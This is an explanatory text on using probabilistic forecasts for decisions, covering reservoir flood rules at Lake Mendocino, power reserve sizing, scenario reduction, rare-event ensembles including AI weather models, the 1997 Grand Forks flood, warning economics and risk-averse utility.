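The lake stores water for dry summers and has to keep space free for winter floods. Under the old 1950s rules, the Army Corps applied a fixed seasonal limit on storage. In midwinter, managers had to release everything above 68,400 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) as quickly as feasible, whatever the forecast. After a wet December and a dry spring, this could leave the lake short of water all summer.

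An engineer at Sonoma Water, the local water agency, developed an alternative that uses a 15-day ensemble of river-flow forecasts. Each day, a program runs every ensemble member through the reservoir as if the managers released no water. For each lead time, it calculates the share of members in which the lake would rise above 111,000 acre-feet and compares this with the maximum set by a "risk curve". If the share exceeds the maximum, the program finds the release that brings it down to that limit. Since each member is a complete 15-day sequence of inflows, the calculation accounts for storms that come in quick succession.

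The risk curve replaces the cost–loss ratio, so nobody has to put a price on a flood or on lost water. This makes the method slightly different from expected-cost minimisation. A curve that allows more risk at longer lead times also reflects the value of waiting, because managers can still respond to a later forecast.

*Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of four forecast-based rules that were candidates to replace the old one. The simulations covered 1985 to 2017, with forecasts reconstructed for each day, and eight artificial storms on the scale of a 1-in-200-year or 1-in-500-year flood. Three of the rules used the ensemble. The fourth switched between three seasonal limits based on a single forecast of inflow over the next five days.

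| Rule | Median storage on 10 May | Peak spill, 1-in-100-year level | Expected flood damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, no forecasts | baseline | baseline | $15.23 million |
| Ensemble, no seasonal limit | +27% | −61% | $15.13 million |
| Ensemble, extra winter storage up to 80,050 acre-feet | +15% | −79% | $14.94 million |
| The same, with refilling from mid-February | +20% | −80% | $14.92 million |
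| Five-day single forecast | +18% | −61% | $15.20 million |

All four rules saved more water for the summer without raising total flood damage. Uncontrolled spills over the dam fell sharply, but damage hardly changed, because about three-quarters of it occurs around Guerneville, and Lake Mendocino and the larger Lake Sonoma together collect water from only 15% of the land that drains to that town.

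The last two rows are the closest comparison of probabilities with a point forecast, because both rules allowed about 11,000 acre-feet of extra winter storage. The ensemble rule kept slightly more water and reduced spills more, but it could also lower the lake as far as necessary before an extreme storm, whereas the five-day rule could lower it only 10,000 acre-feet below the old limit. Five-day forecasts were also missing from the archives for much of the period, so the engineers used the ensemble's mean or its 75% quantile instead. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using forecasts at all.

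By the time of this assessment, the Army Corps had already allowed real trials of one of these rules, the ensemble rule with extra winter storage up to 80,050 acre-feet. In mid-March of the wet winter of 2018–19, storage was nearly 10,000 acre-feet higher than it would have been under the old rule, but the extra had gone by early April and the lake ended the season no fuller. In February, the forecasts did not predict that a storm would stall over the river basin, which left managers less time than usual to act, but they still kept the lake and its releases under control.

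The following winter was the third driest in 127 years, and the lake held over 11,000 acre-feet (19%) more water than it otherwise would have. Sonoma Water estimates that this water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021. Results from both winters were consistent with the simulations, which showed the largest benefit in dry years and in years when most of the rain comes early. The trials provide little evidence about extreme floods, because neither included one as large as the artificial storms.

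The permanent rule came in October 2025, but it does not use the ensemble. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) proposed letting managers store up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra water based on five-day single-value forecasts from the National Weather Service. Managers retain full discretion. In the first year under the new manual, they stored 20% more water.

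According to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a project page last updated in June 2026 by the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E) at the University of California San Diego, Lake Mendocino had gained about 54,500 acre-feet of water since 2017 and Lake Sonoma about 76,000 since 2023. Talbot and Yeates estimate that the extra water at these two lakes and at Prado Dam in southern California is worth $124.8 million, compared with $93.4 million spent on research. This is about $500 for each home that the water could supply for a year. The estimate does not separate the value of probabilities from the value of forecasts in general.

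### Two dams on joined rivers

CW3E and its partners later tested that distinction more directly by comparing two ways of using the same ensemble at the two dams above the Yuba and Feather levees. One rule reduced the ensemble to a single inflow volume and looked up a target water level. The other ran every member through a model of the reservoir and limited the share that went above a set level, as at Lake Mendocino. The engineers made two destructive storms, from 1986 and 1997, progressively larger. For each of eight limits on water levels, releases and river flows, they recorded the largest version of each storm that each rule could handle without exceeding the limit.

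Across the 16 comparisons, the rule that used every member did better in nine and equally well in seven. In eight of the nine, it could handle a storm only 2 percentage points larger. For example, it kept the Oroville reservoir within capacity for the 1997 storm scaled up to 110%, against 108% for the single-volume rule and 106% for existing operations. The exception was the New Bullards Bar reservoir in the 1997 storm, where the limit rose from 110% to 130%. The engineers had not established whether the small differences were significant, and the comparisons covered only two storms. The comparison with existing operations is less informative, because both forecast rules also assumed a new spillway that Yuba Water, the local agency, was still designing.

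These results will not transfer everywhere. Talbot and Yeates show that forecasts of heavy rain are most skilful in the western United States, where most floods come from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that forecasters can follow across the Pacific. Skill is lower in the central and south-eastern states, where thunderstorms and tropical weather matter more. A 2024 law nevertheless requires the Army Corps to include forecast-based operations, as far as practicable, whenever it updates a reservoir's manual.

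### Sizing power reserves

Grid operators face a similar problem every hour. They schedule power stations to meet forecast demand and pay others to stand ready in case demand is higher than forecast or wind and solar output is lower. Scheduling the reserve is the first-stage decision, and using it is the correction.

If each MW of reserve costs the same and each MW of shortage does the same damage, the newsvendor rule gives the best amount of reserve. With a reserve price of 5 per MW and a shortage cost of 5,000 per MW, the operator should buy enough that the chance of running out is 5/5,000, or 0.1%. In practice, as Dias Garcia and colleagues describe, operators set reserves to meet a reliability standard, using simple rules based on quantiles, extreme values or the standard deviation of past forecast errors. They also make informal corrections. For example, California's grid operator reported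 that its staff routinely raised their short-term demand forecasts to cover uncertainty.

Like the shop's fixed safety margin, a fixed reserve is too large on easy days and too small on difficult ones. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 100 MW on calm days and 300 MW on windy days, and the two are equally common. An operator who aims for a 1% chance of shortage every day needs 233 MW on calm days and 698 MW on windy ones, an average of 465 MW. A fixed reserve would have to be 616 MW to give the same overall chance of shortage. A fixed reserve of 465 MW would cost as much as the varying one but would run out on 3% of days, nearly all of them windy.

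Setting the reserve also requires the joint distribution of errors in the demand, wind and solar forecasts. If each error has a standard deviation of 100 MW and they are independent, the total error has a standard deviation of 173 MW. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they add to the same shortfall, it is 300 MW and the reserve has to be 73% larger.

*Dynamic Sizing of Frequency Control Ancillary Service Requirements for a Philippine Grid* (2023) compared three methods over one week. The existing rule held 2% of forecast demand in reserve in each direction. A static method used the distribution of all past errors and the week's highest demand forecast. A dynamic method used a separate distribution for each hour of the week, based on errors at similar times. On average the dynamic method required less reserve than the static one, but both required more than the 2% rule, and most hours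 appeared to need more than the rule provided. In this case, using the distribution revealed a shortage and would have raised costs in the short term. The comparison did not cover the blackouts that the reserves would have prevented.

*Dynamic Dimensioning of Frequency Containment Reserves* (2024) studied the Nordic reserves that respond automatically to keep the grid's frequency stable. It compared the current fixed reserve size with one that changes hourly, over every hour of a year. The hourly method gave a lower total probability of imbalances larger than the reserve. Because this method relies on a forecast of each hour's volatility, the study also tested it with errors added to the forecasts. It remained better than the fixed approach until the errors reached about 25–30%, which gives grid operators a useful target for forecast quality.

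A newer method, in *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026), uses the day's conditions to build separate error distributions for demand, wind and solar, then merges them into one for the whole grid. The operator can trace each reserve requirement to the source of the uncertainty, which makes the requirement easier to explain to power companies.

### How many scenarios, and which ones

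The power company's problem was easy to solve by hand because it had only four scenarios. A real planner usually draws scenarios at random from a predictive distribution, and Islip and colleagues point out that a small sample can lead to a poor first decision. A sample of ten would miss the company's highest-demand scenario about 35% of the time. The company would then usually book 100 MWh, at a true expected cost of 10,700 instead of 5,100. Different samples can also give different schedules, which is the drawback for grid operators mentioned earlier.

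No fixed number of scenarios is always enough. A planner can check whether a sample size is large enough by solving the problem with several different samples of that size and calculating the average cost of each resulting decision on a much larger, fresh set of scenarios. If the decisions cost about the same, the samples are large enough; otherwise, the planner needs more scenarios or better ones.

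The full calculation grows in proportion to the number of scenarios, and solving time can grow much faster when the problem includes yes-or-no decisions or non-linear costs. Planners therefore often draw a large sample and reduce it to a few representative scenarios. Some methods choose scenarios that resemble the original distribution, for example by matching its averages and spread. Others choose them by their effect on the decision, for example by grouping scenarios when each candidate plan costs about the same from one to the next. The second approach can need fewer scenarios, since two quite different demand patterns may have the same best booking.

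Reducing the number of scenarios takes time, which is a problem for a factory that resets its machines every few minutes. Islip and colleagues trained a neural network to turn the current conditions directly into a small set of scenarios, so most of the computing happens in advance. They tested it on four kinds of problem, including factory capacity and investment portfolios, and report strong results.

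How the scenarios are made also affects costs. Jia, Schrotenboer and Chen (2024), in *Scenario Predict-then-Optimize for Data-Driven Online Inventory Routing*, studied a warehouse that restocks many shops by truck and must decide both quantities and routes. They measured how much each method closed the cost gap between planning for average demand and knowing demand perfectly. The best point-forecast method closed 30.2% of the gap. Scenarios made by adding past errors to a forecast closed 51.0%, and scenarios sampled from a neural network's quantile forecasts closed 61.6%. The tests used artificial data and spare-parts orders from SAIC Volkswagen in China. The past-errors method did as well as the neural network when demand was easy to predict, but fell behind on the more complicated real data.

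The simpler of the two versions performed better. It fixed one delivery plan for all scenarios, carried out the first step and then planned again with new forecasts. The other version let later deliveries differ between scenarios but did worse, possibly because the larger problem was harder to solve well.

Decisions with many stages are harder still. If a reservoir manager considers ten possible inflows each day, a week has 10 million possible sequences. A common shortcut is to treat the problem as two-stage, assuming that everything becomes known straight after the first decision. This underestimates the cost of later corrections, so it tends to favour waiting. Another shortcut is to use a single forecast at each stage and replan whenever a new one arrives. Peršak and Anjos prefer this for trading electricity with a battery, partly because realistic scenarios of future prices are difficult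 to produce. They trained the forecast on how good the whole resulting sequence of decisions was, and it outperformed both an ordinary forecast and one trained on each decision separately. They did not compare it with a method that plans over many scenarios.

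## Rare events with high costs

The power company's worst scenario had a 10% chance. Many decisions depend on much less likely events, such as a river rising over a city's levees or a heatwave hotter than any on record. Point forecasts and climatological forecasts almost always miss these events, for different reasons.

As with the flood barrier, a point forecast misses a rare event because the event is never the most likely outcome and barely changes the average. If tomorrow has a 97% chance of reaching 30°C and a 3% chance of reaching 42°C, the mean is 30.4°C, and a hospital planning for that temperature would not prepare for 42°C.

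Developers train many AI weather models to minimise squared error, so the models predict the mean. A single physics-based simulation can reach an extreme by chance, but an average rarely does. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that when heat broke a local record in 2022, ECMWF's main single simulation was hotter than its ensemble average more than 80% of the time. They argue that several studies found AI models worse at extremes because the researchers compared an AI model's mean prediction with a single simulation.

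A climatological forecast gives the rare event the same small probability every day, so a user whose C/L is above that probability never acts. A climatology built directly from past observations also gives zero probability to anything beyond the historical record, as *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Raising the probability on a few days

Suppose an event happens on one day in 1,000 and causes a loss of 1,000,000, and protection costs 30,000, so the user's C/L is 0.03. A user who relies on climatology never protects and loses 1,000,000 per 1,000 days on average.

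Suppose a forecast gives a 6% probability on 10 of those days and about 0.04% on the rest. On average, 0.6 of the one expected event then falls on the 10 high-probability days. Protecting on those days costs 300,000, and the remaining 0.4 of an event has an expected cost of 400,000, so the total expected cost is 700,000, compared with 1,000,000 without protection. On average, protection is still unnecessary on more than nine of the 10 days it is used.

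A vaguer forecast might spread the same 0.6 expected events over 30 days, at 2% each. The forecast risk on those days would still be 20 times the usual level, but it would never reach the 3% threshold, so the forecast would save this user nothing. For a rare event, a forecast has value only if it concentrates enough of the risk on a few days to reach the user's threshold.

The C/L values that Richardson collected show how much concentration real users need, although they come from studies dating from 1962 to 2001. To justify acting against a one-in-1,000 event, the forecast would have to multiply its usual probability by 10 for the most cautious airline loading extra fuel, 20 to 50 for orchard owners, 30 for raisin growers and 125 for road gritting. Most of the events these users worry about are much more common than that, so their forecasts need a smaller proportional increase in probability.

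Forecasts can be useful even when the probabilities they give are low. *Making Low Probability forecasts of High Impact Hydrological Events more useful* (Pillosu, Hewson and Zsoter, 2025) describes an ECMWF system that estimates the chance of very heavy rain at a single point. Before extreme events its probabilities are often only 1–5%, which users may find hard to act on. The paper reports a clear financial benefit, based on a calculation of the forecasts' potential economic value.

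Richardson found a similar pattern for daily rainfall above 20 mm, which occurred about 2% of the time. Five days ahead, the ensemble gave users with low cost-loss ratios up to about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts, but its value averaged equally over all possible ratios was only 6%. An average score for a rare event can therefore make a forecast look nearly useless even when it is very useful to the people who need it most.

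### Grand Forks, 1997

The Red River of the North flows between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. In the winter of 1996–97, many parts of the region had more than 100 inches of snow. On 27 February, government forecasters predicted that the river's spring peak at East Grand Forks would be 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet with a normal amount. The city had survived the record flood of 48.8 feet in 1979.

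A National Weather Service timetable shows that forecasters were still giving the 49-foot figure on 13 April, more than six weeks later. By then, a blizzard had added the equivalent of 2 to 3 inches of water to the river basin. *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022), a fact sheet from the US disaster agency FEMA, gives the earth levees' protection as 52 feet, which is 49 feet plus a 3-foot safety margin.

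On 14 April the forecasters issued their first forecast of the actual crest, 50 feet. They raised it in steps to 54 feet by the evening of 18 April. That day levees failed on both sides of the river, at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet. The river peaked at 54.35 feet on 22 April. The National Weather Service's *Event Overview* puts the damage along the American part of the river at about $4 billion, of which $3.6 billion was in or near the two cities. The flood damaged 83% of the homes in Grand Forks, and 90% of its 52,500 residents left. Nobody died as a direct result.

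The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of a survey after the flood, compares outlooks with results for 12 of the years from 1980 to 1997, and the river reached or passed the higher of the two figures in 6 of them. But many users thought the two figures were a minimum and a maximum. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* acknowledges that the forecasters had not calculated any scenario with above-normal rain or snow.

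A rough distribution would have been easy to make. *El Niño Policy Issues*, from Oceanography in the 21st Century, draws on an analysis by the policy researcher Roger Pielke and puts the uncertainty of the outlooks at about 10%, or 4.9 feet. If errors follow a bell curve around 49 feet, the river had a 27% chance of passing 52 feet if 4.9 feet is one standard deviation, and about an 11% chance if it is two.

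With $3.6 billion at stake, the expected damage was then between $400 million and $1 billion. This calculation relies on hindsight, since nobody knew the damage in advance, and workers might not have had time to build the levees much higher. But it suggests that even expensive precautions, such as moving property out of the lowest districts in March, deserved serious consideration. In MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007), Lynn Stauss, who was mayor of East Grand Forks during the flood, said residents would have prepared better if forecasters had been more precise or had stressed the uncertainty.

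An ensemble of weather scenarios would have missed part of the risk, because every member would have gone through the same faulty conversion from predicted flow to water level. The forecasters had no measurements at such high flows to base this conversion on. A later analysis found that the actual level was about 3.8 feet above the one they would have calculated from their own simulated flow. The river's very gentle slope accounted for 2 feet of this, and bridges for 0.8 feet. Adding the errors of past outlooks to the 49-foot figure would have covered some of this uncertainty, because the level at a given flow had also varied by several feet in earlier years.

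Forecasters now publish a distribution for the river's peak level. In January 2026, the National Weather Service's *Probabilistic Hydrologic Outlook* (2026) gave Grand Forks a 50% chance of a peak above 32.6 feet by late April, a 10% chance of one above 42 feet and a 5% chance of one above 44.1 feet. The chance of major flooding, which starts at 46 feet, was below 5%, compared with a long-run figure of 9%. To make the outlook, forecasters start a river model from current conditions and run it with the weather of each of 70 past years. The outlook gives no river levels for probabilities below 5%, and 70 scenarios are too few to estimate much smaller probabilities reliably.

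### Events missing from the ensemble

If an event has probability p, the chance that it appears in none of M independent ensemble members is (1 − p)^M. The table gives this chance for two rare events.

| Members | Smallest probability above zero | Event with a 1% chance is missing | Event with a 0.1% chance is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 2% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 13% | 82% |
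| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% | 37% |
| 7,424 | 0.01% | 0% | 0.06% |

Suppose a user can pay 5,000 to prevent a loss of 1,000,000, so C/L is 0.005. On a day with a 1% risk, protecting costs 5,000 and not protecting costs 10,000 on average. If the user relies on a perfect 50-member ensemble, no member predicts the event on 61% of these days, and the user does not protect. The average cost over all days with a 1% risk is about 8,000, so the user loses 3,000 of the 5,000 that a good forecast should save because the ensemble is too small.

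Small samples also cause needless action. If the true risk is only 0.1%, at least one of the 50 members will show the event about 5% of the time. The forecast probability is then at least 2%, which is at least 20 times the true risk, and the user pays for protection that isn't worth buying.

An event can still happen when it appears in none of an ensemble's 50 members. An event with a probability of nearly 6% would be missing from 5% of such ensembles. Users can estimate the remaining risk by checking how often the event followed a forecast of zero in past records, but for a very rare event they need a very long record.

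*Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) notes that an ensemble of M members can give probabilities only in steps of 1/M, which is 25% for the four-member physics-based ensemble in its comparison. With 50 members, all users with ratios below 0.02 have to follow the same rule of acting if any member shows the event, so a user with a ratio of 0.015 would make the same decisions as one with a ratio of 0.001.

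Sampling noise also makes a small ensemble look more informative than it is. In an example from *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026), 90% of the forecast probabilities lie between 10% and 60% with 10 members, and between 19% and 41% with 100 members. Much of the extra spread with 10 members is chance variation that does not reflect differences in how often the event happens.

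Richardson calculated how ensemble size affects the value of forecasts to users, using an idealised ensemble with perfectly reliable probabilities. For an event that happens half the time, going from 10 to 50 members helped all users, and further members added little. For an event that happens 5% of the time, going beyond 50 members helped mainly users with low cost-loss ratios. For an event that happens 1% of the time, and users mostly with low ratios, ensembles of several hundred members could still help. A standard score that weights all ratios equally improved little beyond 30 to 50 members, so weather centres that used it to choose an ensemble size would underestimate how many members users with low ratios need.

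A remedy that takes less computation is to fit a smooth curve to the ensemble members and read the rare event's probability off its tail. *Making use of the information in ensemble weather forecasts* gives the example of a business that goes bankrupt if the temperature drops below freezing in the next 10 days, an event with a 1% chance. Counting the members that predict freezing estimates this probability poorly unless the ensemble has many more than 100 members. A curve fitted to the ensemble and to past forecast errors gives a probability for any temperature, but for rare events that probability depends on the shape of the curve where there are few or no data.

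### What AI ensembles add

AI models make very large ensembles practical. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, started 7,424 forecasts on each day of summer 2023, using AI models trained on past weather. Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, compared the results with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. The two ensembles had similar forecast skill overall. About 5.8% of the observed temperatures over land fell outside the range of the 50 members, compared with 0.6% for the 7,424.

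Even with a perfect ensemble of 50, the outcome would be above the highest member or below the lowest about 4% of the time (2 in 51), so size alone explains most of the small ensemble's misses. With a perfect ensemble of 7,424, this would happen about 0.03% of the time. The real ensemble of 7,424 missed at least 20 times as often, so its probabilities for one-in-1,000 events are less accurate than its size suggests. A single 15-day forecast takes about a minute, so running all 7,424 one after another would take about five days.

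Better ensembles of ordinary size also help. Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, with records defined by 1979–2017 data. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's share to 9–16%, but partly by predicting too many records. Three days ahead, records happened 72% as often as the corrected forecasts implied, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2 and 148% for the uncorrected ensemble. Users with low cost–loss ratios would therefore protect too often with the corrected forecasts and too rarely with the uncorrected ones.

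Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts of weather further beyond past records, because AI models learn from past weather and might fail in unprecedented conditions. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, also for 2022. The AI ensembles were better for record heat and cold in nearly every test, and for heat their advantage grew as the threshold moved further past the old record. For wind, their advantage shrank for larger records and longer lead times. The physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records in one of the two studies and too many extreme ones in the other. The studies judged forecasts against different data, and Van Velthoven and colleagues found that this choice alone can reverse a ranking of single forecasts.

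The evidence is weaker for other hazards. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) created 50-member ensembles by slightly changing the starting conditions of three single-forecast AI models. These ensembles captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain, but performed worse than physics-based ensembles and AI models designed to produce ensembles.

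More ensemble members do not help if the model draws them from the wrong distribution. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained an AI model to forecast weekly sea levels at eight places on the US East Coast and drew 500 members for each forecast. The forecasts were good for each place separately, but random draws from past years showed more realistically how sea levels at the different places vary together. The ensemble would therefore be a poor guide for an agency that has to share pumps or emergency crews between several cities.

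Users with extremely low cost-loss ratios still gain little. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, measured the relative economic value of their own AI ensemble, another AI ensemble and ECMWF's ensemble. For rain, wind and large-scale pressure patterns, all three provided little or no value at ratios below about 0.01.

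One likely reason is that the events in such tests are often more common than the user's C/L. If an event happens on 5% of days and C/L is 0.005, a user without a forecast should protect every day. A forecast can save money only by identifying days when the risk is below 0.5%, and an ensemble of 50 members cannot establish that even when none of them predicts the event. Rauba and colleagues also found that 200 members were hardly better than 52 at predicting the 95% quantile. However, that quantile is not extreme enough to test the value of a larger ensemble, since two or three of the 52 members already lie beyond it.

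### Warnings that are rarer than the event

A warning system can lose money even when its warnings contain real information. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works out when this happens, using the cost–loss model with yes-or-no warnings. Let s be the long-run frequency of the event, r the cost–loss ratio C/L, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. The average expense per day for a user who acts on every warning is

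C × [sH + (1 − s)F] + L × s(1 − H)

This restates the forecast expense given earlier in terms of H and F. Never acting costs sL. Subtracting and rearranging, the warnings are better than never acting if

H/F > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) / s]

A warning multiplies the odds of the event by H/F, so the condition means that a warning must raise the odds from their long-run level, s/(1 − s), to above the user's break-even odds, r/(1 − r). Equivalently, as for any yes-or-no forecast, the share of warnings followed by the event must exceed C/L. A similar condition applies to a user who would otherwise protect every day, but for rare events never acting is normally cheaper than constant protection.

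The requirement becomes very strict as events become rarer. For a user with a ratio of 0.1:

| Frequency of the event | H/F must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 |

If the system warns on a fraction w of days, the warnings cost wC per day and prevent losses of sHL. They therefore also save money only if w is below sH/r, which means fewer than H/r warnings per event. At a ratio of 0.1, that is fewer than five warnings per event with a hit rate of 50%, and fewer than one warning for every five events with a hit rate of 2%.

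Hit rates usually fall towards zero as events become more extreme, because the highest forecast values and the highest observed values coincide less often. Stephenson argues that the cost–loss ratio cannot also fall towards zero, because any loss has an upper limit. The hit rate H therefore eventually drops below the cost–loss ratio r, and the system has to warn less often than the event occurs. This result would not apply to a system that kept a high hit rate for extreme events without many false alarms, so it is a reason both to improve forecasts of extremes and to be careful with warnings.

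Stephenson's worked example is a hazard, such as freezing, that occurs on one day in 30, causes a loss of 1 and costs 0.1 to protect against. The forecaster can choose how readily to warn, but a higher hit rate always brings more false alarms. However readily the forecaster warns, the odds of a warning are 10 times as high on event days as on other days. The table shows the results for a 30-day month, and its last column gives the 99th percentile of the month's total losses and protection costs.

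| Policy | False alarm rate | Hit rate | Warnings per month | Average total | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Lowest average | 0.08 | 0.48 | 2.9 | 0.81 | 3.2 |
| Lowest 99% level, by Stephenson's estimate | 0.23 | 0.75 | 7.4 | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| Always act | 1 | 1 | 30 | 3.00 | 3.0 |

The policy with the lowest average cost already issues nearly three warnings per event. A user who wants to limit the damage in a very bad month should accept more than twice as many warnings. This removes almost all the average saving but reduces the cost of the bad month from 4.0 to 2.8.

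The two aims differ because each false alarm adds a small, predictable expense to the average, while misses cause nearly all the variability. Warning more readily causes more false alarms but prevents misses. The standard deviation of the month's total is about 0.98 for a user who never acts, 0.73 where the average cost is lowest and 0.54 at a false alarm rate of 0.23. It is zero for a user who always acts, because the expense is then the same every month.

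The spread matters even more for rarer events. Without protection, the standard deviation of the total cost is roughly the average divided by the square root of the expected number of events. In a month with one expected event, the standard deviation and the average are about equal. If the event happens on one day in 1,000, the standard deviation is nearly six times the average. Most months then cost nothing, so the average describes no single month well.

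With this system, a user with a ratio of 0.1 can reduce average cost only if the event happens on more than about one day in 91. For rarer events, the event's probability would not exceed 10% even after the strictest warnings. Stephenson assumes that the event has the same underlying probability every day and days are independent. Real hazards such as heatwaves tend to cluster, which makes very bad months more likely.

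### When a few losses dominate the average

These calculations treat the loss L as known. If losses vary, a risk-neutral user needs their average, which can be very hard to estimate when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large losses are rare but too frequent to ignore.

The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the probability that a loss is greater than x is 1/x raised to a power called the tail exponent. A smaller exponent gives a heavier tail.

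| Tail exponent | Average loss | Chance of a loss above 100 | Share of the average due to the worst 1% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 158 | 66% |

Suppose a city has records of 100 floods and the true exponent is 1.1. The records have a 37% chance of including none of the worst 1% of floods. In that case, the recorded losses will average about 3.8, while the true average is 11. A planner could not detect the mistake from the records and would spend far too little on protection.

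Estimating the exponent first helps only a little. If the exponent is 1.1 but a planner estimates it as 1.2, the calculated average loss is 6 instead of 11. For protection that costs 0.5, this raises the forecast probability at which the planner would act from 4.5% to 8.3%. The error doesn't matter at a forecast probability of 20%, since the planner should act either way, but at 6% it changes the decision.

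If the losses from an event follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1 or less, their average is infinite. The expected-cost rule would then justify any finite spending to prevent the event, however unlikely it was. In 2020 Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argued that pandemic deaths have a tail of this kind, so single-number forecasts of the death toll are of little use and policy should focus on the extreme outcomes.

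Real losses have an upper limit, because a flood can destroy at most the whole city and a pandemic can kill at most the whole population. The average loss is therefore finite, but it depends heavily on that limit. With an exponent of 0.8, the average loss is about 27 if losses cannot exceed 10,000 and about 75 if they cannot exceed 1,000,000. A planner who uses expected cost in such a case is mainly relying on an assumption about the worst possible outcome.

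Extreme-value methods estimate the probability of events larger than any in the records, along with a range of uncertainty. The analyst fits a curve from a specific family to only the largest values, such as the highest river level in each year. The curve's shape parameter determines whether the tail has an upper limit, falls off quickly or is heavy, meaning that it falls off slowly.

Risser and colleagues' 7,424-member ensemble allowed a rare check of these methods. They fitted extreme-value curves to only 58 of the AI members and used these to estimate the 99.9% quantile of the summer's highest temperature at each place. Compared with the same quantile of the full ensemble, the estimates were about 0.25°C too cool on average and about 4°C too cool in some places. The 95% uncertainty ranges were 2.7°C wide on average and contained the full ensemble's value in 91.7% of places.

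Temperature is fairly easy to extrapolate because it has a physical upper limit and the curves fitted the data well. Flood damage is harder because a small change in the shape parameter can double the average loss.

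## Average cost and the risk of very large losses

A planner who knows the average loss exactly may still have good reasons not to minimise it. The argument for minimising expected cost relies on making many decisions that are independent of each other and small compared with the planner's resources. Good and bad luck then cancel out, so the planner with the lowest expected cost almost certainly pays the least overall.

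A company that faces 100,000 independent risks, each with a 1% chance of losing 1,000, will lose 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 31,000, or 3% of the average. It can treat the average as a predictable expense. A company that faces only one such risk will lose either nothing or 1,000.

Each condition can fail. A town may face an evacuation decision only once in a generation, so it cannot rely on costs averaging out over many decisions. Independence fails when one storm causes many losses. Suppose a state fund pays for floods in 100 towns, each with a 1% chance per year of a flood that costs 1,000,000. The fund's average annual bill is 1,000,000 whether or not the floods are independent. If they are independent, the chance of more than five in a year is below 1 in 1,000. If the towns share a river and always flood together, the fund has a 1% chance each year of owing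 100 million.

The size of a loss matters because a large enough loss stops a firm from making any more decisions. A firm that goes bankrupt in its first flood cannot recover the money through good decisions later.

### Utility

Economists describe an aversion to large losses with a utility function u, which measures how much the user values each level of wealth. For a risk-averse user, u is concave, so each further unit of money lost reduces utility by more than the one before. The user chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is still an average over the predictive distribution, but of utilities instead of costs.

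In the cost–loss model, a user with wealth w who protects has utility u(w − C) for certain. A user who does not protect has u(w − L) with probability p and u(w) otherwise. Protecting is better when

u(w − C) > p × u(w − L) + (1 − p) × u(w)

and rearranging gives the risk-averse threshold:

p > [u(w) − u(w − C)] / [u(w) − u(w − L)]

If u is linear, the threshold is C/L again. A common nonlinear choice is the logarithm, for which losing half of one's wealth is equally bad for rich and poor. Suppose the barrier's owner has 1,200,000, a flood would cost 1,000,000 and a closure costs 20,000. The threshold is then ln(1,200,000 / 1,180,000) / ln(1,200,000 / 200,000) = 0.0168 / 1.792, or about 0.94%, compared with the risk-neutral threshold of 2%.

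| Wealth | Threshold with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|
| 1,050,000 | 0.63% |
| 1,200,000 | 0.94% |
| 2,000,000 | 1.45% |
| 12,000,000 | 1.92% |
| 120,000,000 | 1.99% |

An owner with 12 million can ignore the correction. An owner with 1.2 million would close the barrier every day on a 1% climatological forecast, paying 20,000 each time to prevent an average loss of 10,000. Closing once is reasonable, but 60 closures would use up all the owner's money, so the owner can close it daily only if income covers the cost.

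A better forecast is worth more to a cautious owner than to a risk-neutral one. In the earlier example with a 4% risk on a quarter of days, the forecast saves the risk-neutral owner an average of 500,000 over 100 days. It saves the cautious owner 1,500,000, because without it that owner would close every day.

Insurance is another way to deal with the risk. With a 1% chance of a flood, the cautious owner would pay up to about 21,300 to remove the risk. An insurer with many customers whose risks are independent could profitably charge 12,000. The owner should then buy the cover and, like a risk-neutral owner, leave the barrier open.

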